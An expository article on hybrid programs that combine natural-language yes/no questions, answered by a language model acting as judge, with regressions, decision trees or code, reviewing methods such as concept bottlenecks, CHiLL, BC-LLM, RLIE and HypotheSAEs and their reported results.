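# Programs whose conditions are written in words and judged by language models

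## What is a program whose conditions are written in words?

A hybrid program is a statistical model or computer program with an exact structure and conditions written in ordinary language. The structure may be a weighted sum, a decision tree or a few lines of code. A typical condition is a question such as "Does the note mention drug use?" A language model reads the note and answers the question, and the program then uses the answer like any other value. Researchers have built such programs to predict which patients will return to hospital, sort news articles, estimate credit risk and check whether an automated assistant has followed a company's written policy.

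A hybrid program consists of a *verbal predicate*, a *judge* and a *combiner*. The verbal predicate is the condition, a statement in ordinary language that is true or false of an input and is usually put as a yes/no question. The judge answers that question for a given input. It is now usually a language model, but it can be a person. The combiner is the exact part of the program, which turns the answers into a result. The definition includes the judge because a different model can answer the same question differently, and the program then computes something else.

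### Notation and two examples

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) writes a predicate as $c$, which defines a function $\phi_c(x)$ of the input $x$. For example, the function for "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the same with statements such as "discusses the U.S. Election". It computes the function by giving a language model the predicate and the text in one prompt, and takes the 0 or 1 from the model's reply. The inputs that receive a 1 form the predicate's *extension* under that judge.

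The commonest combiner is logistic regression, which adds up the answers with weights and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y=1$ is the outcome to predict, $b$ is a constant called the intercept, and $w_k$ is the weight on the $k$-th question. In an invented example, a program with an intercept of −2.0 reads a hospital's discharge note and predicts whether the patient will be back within 30 days.

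| Question about the note | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a history of drug use? | 1.2 | yes | 1.2 |
| Does the patient leave with no follow-up appointment scheduled? | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 |
| Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes? | 0.5 | no | 0 |

The total is −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, and sigmoid(0) is 0.50. If the judge had answered no to the first question, the total would be −1.2 and the probability 0.23. For a patient with a no on the other two questions, the same change lowers the probability from 0.31 to 0.12, a smaller drop. A yes about drug use always multiplies the odds by the same factor, $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Anyone can recompute these numbers, but the judge has to decide whether one line about cannabis at college amounts to "a history of drug use".

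The numbers are made up, but the questions are close to real ones. When Feng and colleagues applied their method to notes on heart-failure patients, the questions it found included ones about a history of drug use, uncontrolled diabetes and scheduling follow-up appointments.

So far each answer has been *hard*, a plain yes or no. A judge can also give a *soft* answer, a number in between, such as the probability it assigns to yes. If 0.6 replaces the first yes, the invented program's total becomes −0.48 and its probability becomes 0.38. Soft answers let the judge's doubt affect the result, but their meaning is less definite. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird without a gray breast, which a person would score 0. A soft score might be 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray, and the combiner then receives information that the words "gray breast" do not express. This is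 called *leakage*.

Nor does the combiner have to be a sum. Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023), in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, gave the answers to a decision tree, and their judge was a small network that had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Ordinary code works too. The second invented example is a refund program for an online shop, with three verbal predicates and one exact check:

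```python
def handle(conversation, amount):
    if not judge("Does the customer ask for a refund?", conversation):
        return "continue the conversation"
    if not judge("Has the customer proved their identity?", conversation):
        return "request proof of identity"
    if judge("Does the customer report a defect?", conversation) and amount <= 200:
        return "pay the refund"
    return "pass to a human agent"
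```

Each call to `judge` sends one question and the conversation to a language model and gets back true or false. The amount comes from the order record, and the program compares it with 200 without using a language model.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) builds programs of this sort from written policies. The programs have three kinds of parts: predicates, which are questions with a fixed set of possible answers; extractors, which are deterministic functions that pull values or passages out of the input; and Python code that decides which question applies to which passage and what follows from the answers. One of the test policies shows why conditions in words and conditions in code are both useful. It accepts a research plan if the plan mentions only available tools, refers to them in abstract terms, and ends with a fixed closing tag. Code can find the tag without error, but judging whether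 the plan refers to its tools in abstract terms requires a reader, such as a language model.

### Between equations and prose

Programs like these fall between two purer ways of writing down a model, one of which is the equation. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) record the inputs and outputs of a component of a trained neural network, then search for a short formula that reproduces them. From networks trained on the motion of particles, they recovered the true force laws, including a spring force and repulsions that fall off as $1/r$ and $1/r^2$. Every symbol in such a formula has one meaning, but the formula needs numbers as inputs. It can use distances and charges, but it can't directly use a history of drug use described in a doctor's note.

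At the other extreme, the whole model is written in prose. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) writes a model as $f(x;\theta)$, the usual notation for a neural network, except that $\theta$ is a passage of text instead of a list of numerical weights. A language model applies the passage to the input $x$. A second language model trains it by comparing the predictions on a batch of examples with the right answers and rewriting the passage. A person can read everything the procedure has learned but may not be able to follow how it is applied, because the first language model takes in the passage and the input together, and its result need not depend on any intermediate value.

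A hybrid program confines interpretation to the functions $\phi_k$, and everything after them is arithmetic or code. Mazza and Levi call this compiling a policy, as opposed to interpreting it. To measure one effect of this difference, they ran each system five times on the task of identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user's last message refers to. Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) executing a compiled program changed their output at least once on 5–7% of the samples. Two large reasoning models that were given the whole task did so on 26% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 37% (GPT-5.5).

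That is a big gap, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the task up. Mazza and Levi also switched off reasoning in the models that answered the small questions, partly for stability. And a badly worded question can get the same wrong answer five times in a row. Their programs are only as correct as the policy interpretation of the strong model that guided the search, and they leave verification an open problem.

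### Why put a model in words?

People write conditions in words mostly because the alternatives are hard to read. Zhong and colleagues start from a common task in data analysis, in which someone groups a large number of user queries by computer and wants to know what the groups are. The standard method describes each group by a point in a space of many dimensions, which means nothing to a person, while a description such as "asks about COVID symptoms" is easy to understand. They also use weights here, to describe which texts are typical of a collection. With a weight of −5 on "is in English" and 3 on "is sports-related", an English text about something else scores −5 and a sports text in another language scores 3, so sports texts in other languages count as the most typical.

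In some fields, the law gives people another reason to use models they can explain. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) gives the example of American consumer lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain adverse decisions. Medicine has no such statute, but clinicians also tend to favor simple models whose weights they can inspect.

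People want to find mistakes in a program as well as read it. In the invented readmission program, a nurse who knows the patient can object that the answer to the first question is wrong, and a physician who has never met the patient can object that 1.2 is too much weight for it. With a standard neural network, they could object only to the final number. Some evidence suggests that practitioners find the verbal form more meaningful. Feng and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate how predictive the inputs of several readmission models seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3. The questions from their own method averaged 2.5, while the inputs of the other models, including the hospital's existing one, averaged 2.1 or less. However, four raters is not many, and the judge may answer a question badly even if it sounds predictive.

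### From concept bottlenecks to CHiLL

The design is older than language models that can answer questions. By 2009, some systems already recognized faces or animals by first predicting named attributes. They fell out of favor when networks trained directly from pixels to labels became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea and gave it its current name. A *concept bottleneck model* has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ scores the input $x$ on a set of named concepts and $f$ computes the prediction from those scores alone. To build one, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match people's labels for its concept.

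People both chose and labelled the concepts. For 36,369 knee X-rays, they used ten concepts that radiologists already use to grade arthritis, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112, such as wing color and beak shape. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441, in units of the arthritis grade). On the birds, they did somewhat worse, getting the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Their error rate was about 24% when training could not adjust the concepts to suit the final task.

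The bottleneck lets a person intervene in the model's prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the image can correct that one score and get a new grade, much as flipping an answer changed the readmission probability above. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially. The correction only changes a value inside the model, so the new grade does not show whether removing a real bone spur would ease the arthritis.

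According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), later versions set out to remove the cost of labelling every image, for instance by having a language model generate the concepts and an image–text matching model score them.

With text, a language model can answer the question directly. McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, did this for hospital records. They used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that fits on a single graphics processor, so that a hospital would not have to send patients' records to an outside company. A hard answer was 1 if "yes" was the model's most probable next word. A soft answer was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They split long notes into up to four pieces and kept the highest value, so a yes in any piece counted as a yes for the patient. A logistic regression then combined the answers, with a weight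 for each question.

Three of McInerney and colleagues' tasks were to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, whether the patient would die in hospital, and which of several conditions the patient had. Most of the questions for these tasks came from the ten most common diagnosis codes, so the team could check the answers against the codes. The fourth task was to sort chest X-ray reports under 12 labels, and a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions for it, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"

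The model's answers predicted readmission and death about as well as the recorded codes, or better. They did worse at identifying conditions, where the codes had an advantage because the outcome was derived from the codes. On all four tasks, the small models did worse than a fine-tuned neural network and a regression on 30,000 individual words. Using hard answers lowered AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by a further 0.02 to 0.09.

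In one hand-picked case, the program's readable form helped the radiologist check a prediction. The program had labelled a report as showing edema (fluid in the lungs), which did not match the reference label. The radiologist looked up which answers had led to the prediction, found that they described the report accurately, reread it, and decided that the reference label was wrong. Nobody could have traced a neural network's output this way.

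McInerney and colleagues also noted that "Is the patient at risk of death?" would be an excellent question for predicting death but useless for understanding the prediction, because the judge would have to make the whole prediction to answer it. They warned that even with a better question, it is hard to be sure that the judge is responding to what was asked. They advised using questions whose answers a person can easily check against the record.

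In CHiLL, experts wrote the questions. In the 2026 system of Butler and colleagues, one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both writes ten yes/no questions and answers them, and a logistic regression again weighs the answers. On credit risk this reached 69.0% accuracy, against 50.7% when the same model judged each applicant directly. Some of that gain comes from having labelled examples, which the direct method lacked, since a regression on word counts fitted to the same labels reached 62.3%. On news topics, where the category names are nearly self-explanatory, asking directly was more accurate, at 89.7% against 81.3%. Some of the credit questions were numerical thresholds, such as whether an applicant had at least one account insolvent for over 60 days. A line of code could check that exactly, but here a language model answers it, and any mistake it makes enters the data from which the regression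 learns its weights.

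## How are the questions chosen and weighted?

Weights are easier to choose than questions. Once a judge has answered every question for every training example, the answers form a table of zeros and ones, and standard regression software finds the best weights in seconds. The software can change a weight slightly, compute whether the predictions improve, and keep going in the direction that helps. This doesn't work for questions, because their wording can't be adjusted in small numerical steps. Changing "drug use" to "drug dependence" changes the answer for some patients but not others, and there is no gradient, or slope, to show beforehand which change of wording would help.

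Trying out wordings also takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to answer each candidate question for every example. With 1,000 hospital notes and 500 candidates, the judge must give 500,000 answers, and the pool may still lack the right question. Feng and colleagues give the example of smoking status, which someone could narrow to whether the patient has quit, widen to substance use in general, or vary in endless other ways.

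The method that takes the least computation is to have a language model write a list of questions once and then fit weights to the answers. Butler and colleagues measured how much it helps to keep searching for better questions. After each round, their system gives the language model the examples that the regression got wrong, the share of "yes" answers to each question in each class, and the change in accuracy when each question is left out. The model rewrites the list, and the system keeps the new version only if it predicts better in cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation). A search took about 5,000 judge calls, each answering all ten questions for one example.

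Average test accuracy over three tasks rose from 60.9% with the first list to 63.8% after the search. Nearly all the gain came from the first few accepted rewrites. On news topics, where the first list already covered the obvious distinctions, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.3%. Each test split had only 100 examples, so a change of a few points on any one task is weak evidence of improvement or decline.

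### From a direction to a sentence

Zhong and colleagues get around the missing gradient by searching for something other than words. They turn each text $x$ into an *embedding* $e_x$, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then replace each question with a direction $v_k$ in the same space, and the judge's answer with a dot product:

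$$\phi_k(x) \approx v_k \cdot e_x$$

The dot product is large when the text's embedding points the same way as $v_k$. It changes smoothly as $v_k$ changes, so gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the prediction error) can find good directions. If the best question is "is sports-related", $v_k$ should end up pointing toward the embeddings of sports articles.

A reader can't interpret a direction on its own, so the next step is to put it into words. The program sorts a sample of texts by their dot product with the direction. A language model reads the sorted list and proposes descriptions of the kind of text found near the end. The judge answers each description, phrased as a question, for the texts in the sample, and the program keeps the five candidates whose answers correlate best with the dot products.

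The first set of questions is refined in rounds, because each wording misses some of what its direction captured. In each round, the program sets the answers to each question to zero in turn to find the question whose removal worsens the fit least. It drops that question, keeps the judge's real answers to the others, and uses gradient descent again to find a replacement direction. A language model then puts the new direction into words as candidate questions, and the program picks the one that fits best. Zhong and colleagues ran ten of these rounds.

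To check whether it finds the right questions, the method was tested on five collections of texts whose topics were already known. Each collection had between 4 and 21 topics, which the method had to rediscover from the texts alone. The score, F1, combines the share of texts with a yes that belong to the true topic and the share of the topic's texts that get a yes. It is 1 when the question and the topic pick out exactly the same texts. The full method averaged 0.64, compared with 0.27 for a language model that only read sample texts and proposed questions. Without the rounds of replacement, the method scored 0.53. With replacement, but with candidates picked at random instead of by their match to a direction, it scored 0.56. The full method also did best on a classification task with 20 classes of news article, each defined by a topic, a place and a language (0.73, compared with 0.51 for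 only proposing questions).

An average of 0.64 leaves room for many near misses. These come from a collection of encyclopedia articles:

| True topic | Topic named in the question found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| artist | music | 0.37 |
| book | literary works | 0.64 |
| animal | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.65 |
| plant | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.68 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.96 |
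| athlete | sports | 0.98 |

The animal and plant rows score as they do because the method merged two topics of equal size into one question, and a question that covers both perfectly scores 2/3 on each. The artist row is worse, since a painter has nothing to do with music and an album is not an artist. GPT-4 rated the similarity of the wordings and put all six pairs in the same middle category, "related". The wordings are about equally close in every pair, but the sets of texts they apply to range from a poor match to a nearly perfect one. Measuring how well the sets match requires running the judge on the texts.

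Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow, because the judge has to answer many candidate questions about many texts, and that it sometimes produces redundant questions.

### Testing a question on data that its author has not seen

Several lists of questions often fit the data about equally well, and a method that returns only one does not show this. BC-LLM, a method by Feng and colleagues, uses Bayesian inference to return a sample of lists in which well-supported questions appear more often. The sample approximates the probability of each list given the data.

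Before the search, a language model reads each note once and writes down short phrases that describe it, such as "diabetes". In each round of the search, the program removes one question from the current list and sets aside half of the data. On the other half, a regression finds the phrases that add most to what the remaining questions already predict. A language model reads the top phrases and proposes ten replacement questions. If "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" rank high, for example, it may propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" The judge answers all ten questions for each note in a single call. The program then draws one of the ten questions, favoring those that predict well, and decides whether to accept it.

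In the simplest version, with a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{outcomes set aside} \mid \text{outcomes seen},\ \text{new list})}{p(\text{outcomes set aside} \mid \text{outcomes seen},\ \text{old list})}\right\}$$

The program always accepts a new list that makes the set-aside outcomes more probable. It sometimes accepts a worse list too, which keeps the search from settling on one too early, but it rarely does so if the new list predicts many of the outcomes less well. Suppose the new list makes the actual outcome 1% less probable for each of 500 set-aside patients. The ratio of the new list's probability for all the outcomes to the old list's is then $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, and the program keeps the old list more than 99 times in 100.

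Splitting the data in half is a compromise. Without any data, the language model would propose mostly irrelevant questions, and the program would use its judge calls to reject them. If the program gave the model all the data and relied on it to weigh them correctly, the formula would reduce to accepting every proposal, with no check on the model's mistakes.

#### What the convergence theorem assumes

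Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data, this procedure settles on the right questions. They score a list $\vec{c}$ by the best average log-probability that any weights $\theta$ can reach with it:

$$L(\vec{c}) = \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \theta, \vec{c})\big]$$

As the number of examples grows, the long-run probability that the sampler is at the list with the highest $L$ approaches 1. The language model's proposals don't have to follow any consistent set of prior beliefs. However, the theorem needs several other things to be true:

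- The examples are independent draws from one source.
- There is a single best list, apart from the order of its questions, and it beats every other list by a fixed margin.
- Whenever one place in a list is open, the best question to fill it is one of the true questions still missing, and the language model proposes that question with at least some fixed probability.
- No question's answers duplicate a combination of the others' answers, and the number of possible questions does not grow too fast with the data.

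The second condition is hard to meet with questions in ordinary language. "Does the patient smoke?" and "Is the patient a smoker?" are true of almost the same people, so neither can outperform the other by a margin. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the sample contained many versions of a question about smoking that the data could not distinguish. This does little harm to the predictions. The third condition matters more in practice, because if the language model never proposes a question, no amount of data will add it. The proof also takes the judge's answers as given, so the best list is the best one for that judge.

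#### Birds, invented outcomes and readmissions

The experiment with the smoking questions used real hospital notes but invented outcomes, so that the true questions were known. Feng and colleagues computed each outcome from five facts about the patient: alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement. Medical knowledge could not help the language model, because the outcomes were invented. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a regression that was given the five true questions. Most real problems are harder than this one, where the weights were between 4 and 5 in size. A weight of 5 means that a yes to the question about drugs multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 148.

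Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, building a separate program for each of 37 groups of related species. They did not tell the language model that the labels were species. BC-LLM's average accuracy was 0.680, with an interval from 0.614 to 0.747. A ResNet, a standard image network, reached 0.664 (0.613 to 0.716), and a regression on 312 features that people had labelled reached 0.658 (0.591 to 0.725). These intervals overlap so much that the three methods are best treated as tied. The ResNet was also at some disadvantage because Feng and colleagues retrained only its last layer, on small sets of photographs. The evidence is clearer that more questions did not help, since a pool of 370 that a language model had suggested in advance reached only 0.555.

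The hospital readmission task was the most realistic. The hospital's existing model, which used laboratory values and similar records, had an AUC of 0.60. AUC is another name for AUROC, the ranking measure from the CHiLL experiments, where 0.5 is chance. Feng and colleagues added four questions about the discharge notes, fitted the combined model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose to 0.64, but the interval, 0.58 to 0.70, includes the old value. When a language model chose four questions without the cycle of replacement, the AUC was 0.59.

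The better evidence for the questions is that clinicians rated them above the other models' inputs. After learning which method had produced which inputs, the clinicians also said that some of the questions pointed to things the hospital could change, such as whether patients leave with follow-up appointments.

The readmission sample also shows a drawback of returning many lists: the prediction is an average over the whole sample, which held at most 20 lists, so a reader has several short programs to check instead of one. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the lists, a complex medical history in 59% and uncontrolled diabetes in 41%. "Complex medical history" is surprising because Feng and colleagues use an example prompt that instructs the language model to avoid questions without a clearly defined yes or no, and two doctors could easily disagree about whether a history is complex.

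BC-LLM makes about $nTK$ judge calls for $n$ examples, $K$ questions and $T$ passes through the list, which comes to 1,000 × 5 × 4 = 20,000 for the readmission program. Scoring a fixed pool of $W$ questions one at a time takes $nW$ calls, and $W$ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. BC-LLM makes fewer calls partly because it puts ten candidates into each one, so its 20 rounds still score about 200 candidates. Batching the questions in a fixed pool the same way would also reduce the number of calls.

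### Writing new rules from the worst mistakes

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, look for new questions among the cases that the current program gets most wrong. Their units are rules, such as "Headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity." The judge reads a rule together with an example and answers +1 if the rule points to the positive outcome, −1 if it points to the negative one, and 0 if it does not apply. A logistic regression weighs the answers by minimizing

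$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(y_i, p_i) + \lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_k |w_k| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_k w_k^2\Big)$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second, called the *elastic net*, penalizes large weights. Its absolute values push the weights of weak rules to exactly zero, which removes those rules from the program. Its squares keep the other weights small and stable when two rules overlap. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ by cross-validation.

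The search starts with a language model writing five rules from 20 random examples. The program discards any rule that applies to fewer than 20% of the training examples and fits weights for the rest. It then picks the 20 examples whose predicted probability is furthest from the true outcome. The language model reads these along with the current rules and writes five more. The program keeps at most ten rules each round, and the search ends after three rounds in a row without improvement on separate validation data.

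One task was to predict which of two tweets, by the same person on the same subject, got more retweets. The first rules favored emotional language, vivid detail and urgency, but the regression gave urgency a weight of zero. After the program misjudged a pair of tweets about health insurance, the language model added a rule that clarity matters in news. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.0%, and another rule about personal voice brought it to 70.0%.

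Unlike a judge that answers "Does the note mention drug use?", this one is asked which tweet will get more retweets according to the rule, which is close to the question the whole program is supposed to answer. McInerney and colleagues' objection to asking whether a patient is at risk of death applies here in a milder form, because the judge's own guess about the tweets can affect whether it answers +1 or −1.

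Yang and colleagues ran six tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, detecting stress in Reddit posts (Dreaddit), picking the headline that drew more clicks, predicting which papers get many citations, recognizing AI-written text (LLM Detect), and the retweet task. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, as both rule writer and judge, the fitted program was more accurate on every task than the same model asked directly. The margin ranged from about 2 points on citations and retweets to about 17 on reviews and Dreaddit. In the same tests, the method of Zhong and colleagues did no better than chance on headlines (48.2%) and retweets (50.0%). Both tasks compare two texts with nearly the same content, and an embedding may change little when only the wording differs.

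### Can the language model do the weighing itself?

If a language model can write the rules and apply them one by one, it could perhaps combine them as well, and the regression would be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues tested this with three prompts. The first gave a language model the example and the text of the rules. The second added the fitted weights, and the third also added the combiner's own prediction for that example. These are the accuracies in percent, with the best in each group in bold:

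| Model and method | Reviews | Dreaddit | Headlines | Citations | LLM Detect | Retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | | | | | | |
| Combiner | **70.9** | 82.3 | **67.0** | **64.6** | **90.7** | **65.7** |
| Prompt with rules | 65.7 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 64.4 |
| … and weights | 65.4 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| … and prediction | 69.5 | **82.4** | 66.8 | 57.3 | 89.3 | 64.7 |
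| **Qwen3-235B** | | | | | | |
| Combiner | **71.5** | **79.9** | **60.6** | **61.5** | 88.3 | **66.5** |
| Prompt with rules | 64.5 | 77.3 | 60.0 | 60.4 | **88.4** | 64.5 |
| … and weights | 63.4 | 77.7 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| … and prediction | 66.8 | 79.7 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| **Qwen3-Next-80B** | | | | | | |
| Combiner | **68.3** | **81.1** | 62.9 | **56.3** | **87.6** | **61.9** |
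| Prompt with rules | 66.9 | 74.5 | 62.6 | **56.3** | 84.1 | 57.9 |
| … and weights | 64.7 | 76.2 | **64.1** | 55.2 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| … and prediction | 67.7 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 55.2 | **87.6** | 58.9 |

The combiner wins 13 of the 18 comparisons, ties two and loses three, two of them by 0.1 points. The third loss, with Qwen3-Next-80B on headlines, is less certain because Yang and colleagues report 61.1% for the combiner there in their main results but 62.9% in this comparison. Over all 18 comparisons, the combiner averages 71.5%, while the prompts average 69.0% with the rules alone, 67.6% with the weights added and 69.7% with the prediction added.

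Adding the weights made the answers worse in 12 of 18 cases, although the weights are needed to combine the rules correctly. The last prompt included the combiner's prediction, so a model that copied it would have matched the combiner every time. The models departed from that prediction often enough to lose accuracy in 16 of 18 cases.

This is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it does not prove that the arithmetic in particular belongs outside the language model. The combiner works from separate judge calls, one for each rule, while the prompts make the model apply up to ten rules and combine them at once. None of the prompts contains the individual +1, 0 and −1 answers, and a model given those answers and the weights, and asked only to add them up, might do much better. The search also kept the rules that suited the regression. Still, once the answers exist, the regression takes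 almost no compute and always gives the same total, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) found a similar pattern. A language model that predicted from a growing pool of hypotheses stopped improving after about 20 rounds of search because it had trouble picking the relevant ones. A conventional classifier that used judge-extracted features kept improving up to 40 rounds.

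The regression's probabilities are also usually better calibrated. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it was right. The regression had a smaller gap than the prompt with rules on five of six tasks, for example 0.12 against 0.48 on retweets. The exception was AI-written text, where the gap was 0.25 for the regression and 0.19 for the prompt.

However, the penalty can keep a program's probabilities too close to one half. One headline program had weights of 0.039 on the surprise rule, 0.005 on a rule about relatable scenarios and zero on a third. If its intercept is near zero, its probabilities can only lie between 0.489 and 0.511, although the method was right about two times in three on this task. In effect, the surprise rule determines the prediction whenever it applies, and the rule about relatable scenarios does so only when the surprise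 rule does not apply.

This search also used many tokens (pieces of words), about 12 million per task for roughly 400 labelled examples, or some 30,000 per example.

### Searching first and finding words later

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid most of this work by writing the questions last. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that recodes an embedding as a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text, from which it can rebuild the embedding. Because so few features are active, each one tends to respond to a single recognizable theme. The method, HypotheSAEs, trains this network on the texts without using the outcomes. A regression with the absolute-value penalty then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Next, a language model reads texts that activate a selected feature strongly or weakly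 and describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". The judge checks three candidate descriptions on 200 texts, and the best one becomes the question.

The number of judge calls in the search thus depends on the number of questions wanted, and no longer on the number of texts. On 114,000 speeches from the US Congress, the search took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The method of Zhong and colleagues took 15 hours and cost $69.92 on only 20,000 of the speeches. To build a hybrid program from the result, someone still has to run the judge on the training texts and fit weights to its answers, but only for the final questions.

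The risk in this shortcut is that the words may not match the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on what a mismatch can cost. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the judge answers yes, and let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with a 1 and texts with a 0. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

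Precision is the share of the judge's yeses for which the feature is active, and recall is the share of the feature's active texts that get a yes. If both are 0.9, and $Z$ and $\hat{Z}$ are each 1 for 5% of texts, the question can be up to 0.105 less predictive than the feature. That would be a large loss in Movva and colleagues' experiment on headlines, where all but one of the 15 questions that held up had differences between 0.09 and 0.16. The inequality explains why a good match matters, but it guarantees little unless the description is nearly perfect.

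Each method produced 20 questions for each of three real datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and the speeches). Of the 60 from HypotheSAEs, 45 were statistically significant predictors of the outcome on new texts, compared with 24 from Zhong and colleagues' method. The gain in prediction was smaller, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.66 on headlines. On restaurant reviews, a method that prompts a language model with labelled examples predicted slightly better, but it used questions that almost restate the rating, such as whether the review expresses disappointment with the dining experience.

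Other researchers have since used the same kind of features to detect AI-written text (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) and combined them with formal statistical tests (*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, 2025). In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody has thought of yet, but concede that other tools may work better for acting on known ones. Hybrid programs already divide the work this way, using features to find questions and a language model judge to answer them.

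A question can also predict well for a reason unrelated to what the researcher wants to know. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give an example in which speeches about national parks predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although the parks are not a partisan subject. Every search described here can make this error because it chooses questions by how well they predict. To correct for it, Xu and colleagues compare texts within groups, such as policy areas. Before selecting features, they subtract each group's average from both the features and the outcomes, and give rare groups more weight. In a test with known answers in which the relevant topics were rare, this raised the F1 of the recovered questions from 0.23 to 0.53. The method fails when a difference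 runs in opposite directions in different groups, so in that case they fit a separate effect for each group. Both methods require the researcher to name the groups in advance.

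## How do decision trees and ordinary code use such questions?

In a weighted sum, a yes to one question adds the same amount to the total whatever the other answers are, but in some conditions the effect of one answer depends on another. One of Mazza and Levi's tasks is to decide whether a customer-service agent made the right choice about whether to escalate a conversation (pass it to a human). The agent should escalate if, and only if, the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Escalating therefore counts in the agent's favor if the customer has raised the request that often, and against it otherwise.

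No choice of weights can express this. Let $w_1$ be the weight on "Was escalation warranted?", $w_2$ the weight on "Did the agent escalate?" and $b$ the intercept, and let a positive total mean that the agent acted correctly. The four possible cases require

$$b > 0, \qquad b + w_1 + w_2 > 0, \qquad b + w_1 < 0, \qquad b + w_2 < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 < 0$, which is a contradiction. Mazza and Levi's test set contains the four cases in nearly equal numbers. Even with perfect answers, a weighted sum of these two questions can get at most three of the cases right, or 76% of the conversations.

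A regression could do this with a third input, such as the product of the two answers, but someone would first have to realize that it was needed. With branching, the answer to the first question determines which answer to the second is correct. Code can also count, ask the same question about each part of a long document, and compare numbers exactly.

### Trees with a question at each node

A decision tree starts every input at the same question, the root. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the predicted class. Two systems from 2024 use language models in such trees. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) puts a written set of rules at each node, has a language model apply the rules to pick a branch, and keeps extending the tree where it makes the most errors. The paper calls these trees LLM-Symbolic Programs.

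In *GPTree*, Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose questions about startup founders and kept the question that best separated the successful founders from the rest. They also let venture investors rebuild branches by hand. Of the founders the trees picked, 37% were successful, compared with 10% of all founders in the data and 16% of those GPT-4o picked without a tree. After the investors' edits, 41% of the founders picked were successful, but the trees found fewer of the successful founders.

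*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), short for Agentic Classification Tree, repeatedly rewrites one question at each node instead of choosing from a list of candidates. Each node starts with the question "Does this example belong to the positive class?" The judge is not told what the positive class is, so its answers are little better than guesses, but they still divide the training examples into a yes group and a no group. For each group, a language model reads up to 50 examples whose label matches the answer and up to 50 whose label does not, and describes how they differ. TextGrad, a tool that revises prompts in response to written criticism, then rewrites the question.

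After 10 or 20 rewrites, the program keeps the wording that separated the classes best. It measures this with *Gini impurity*, the usual score for ordinary decision trees. If $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group $D$, then

$$\mathrm{Gini}(D) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

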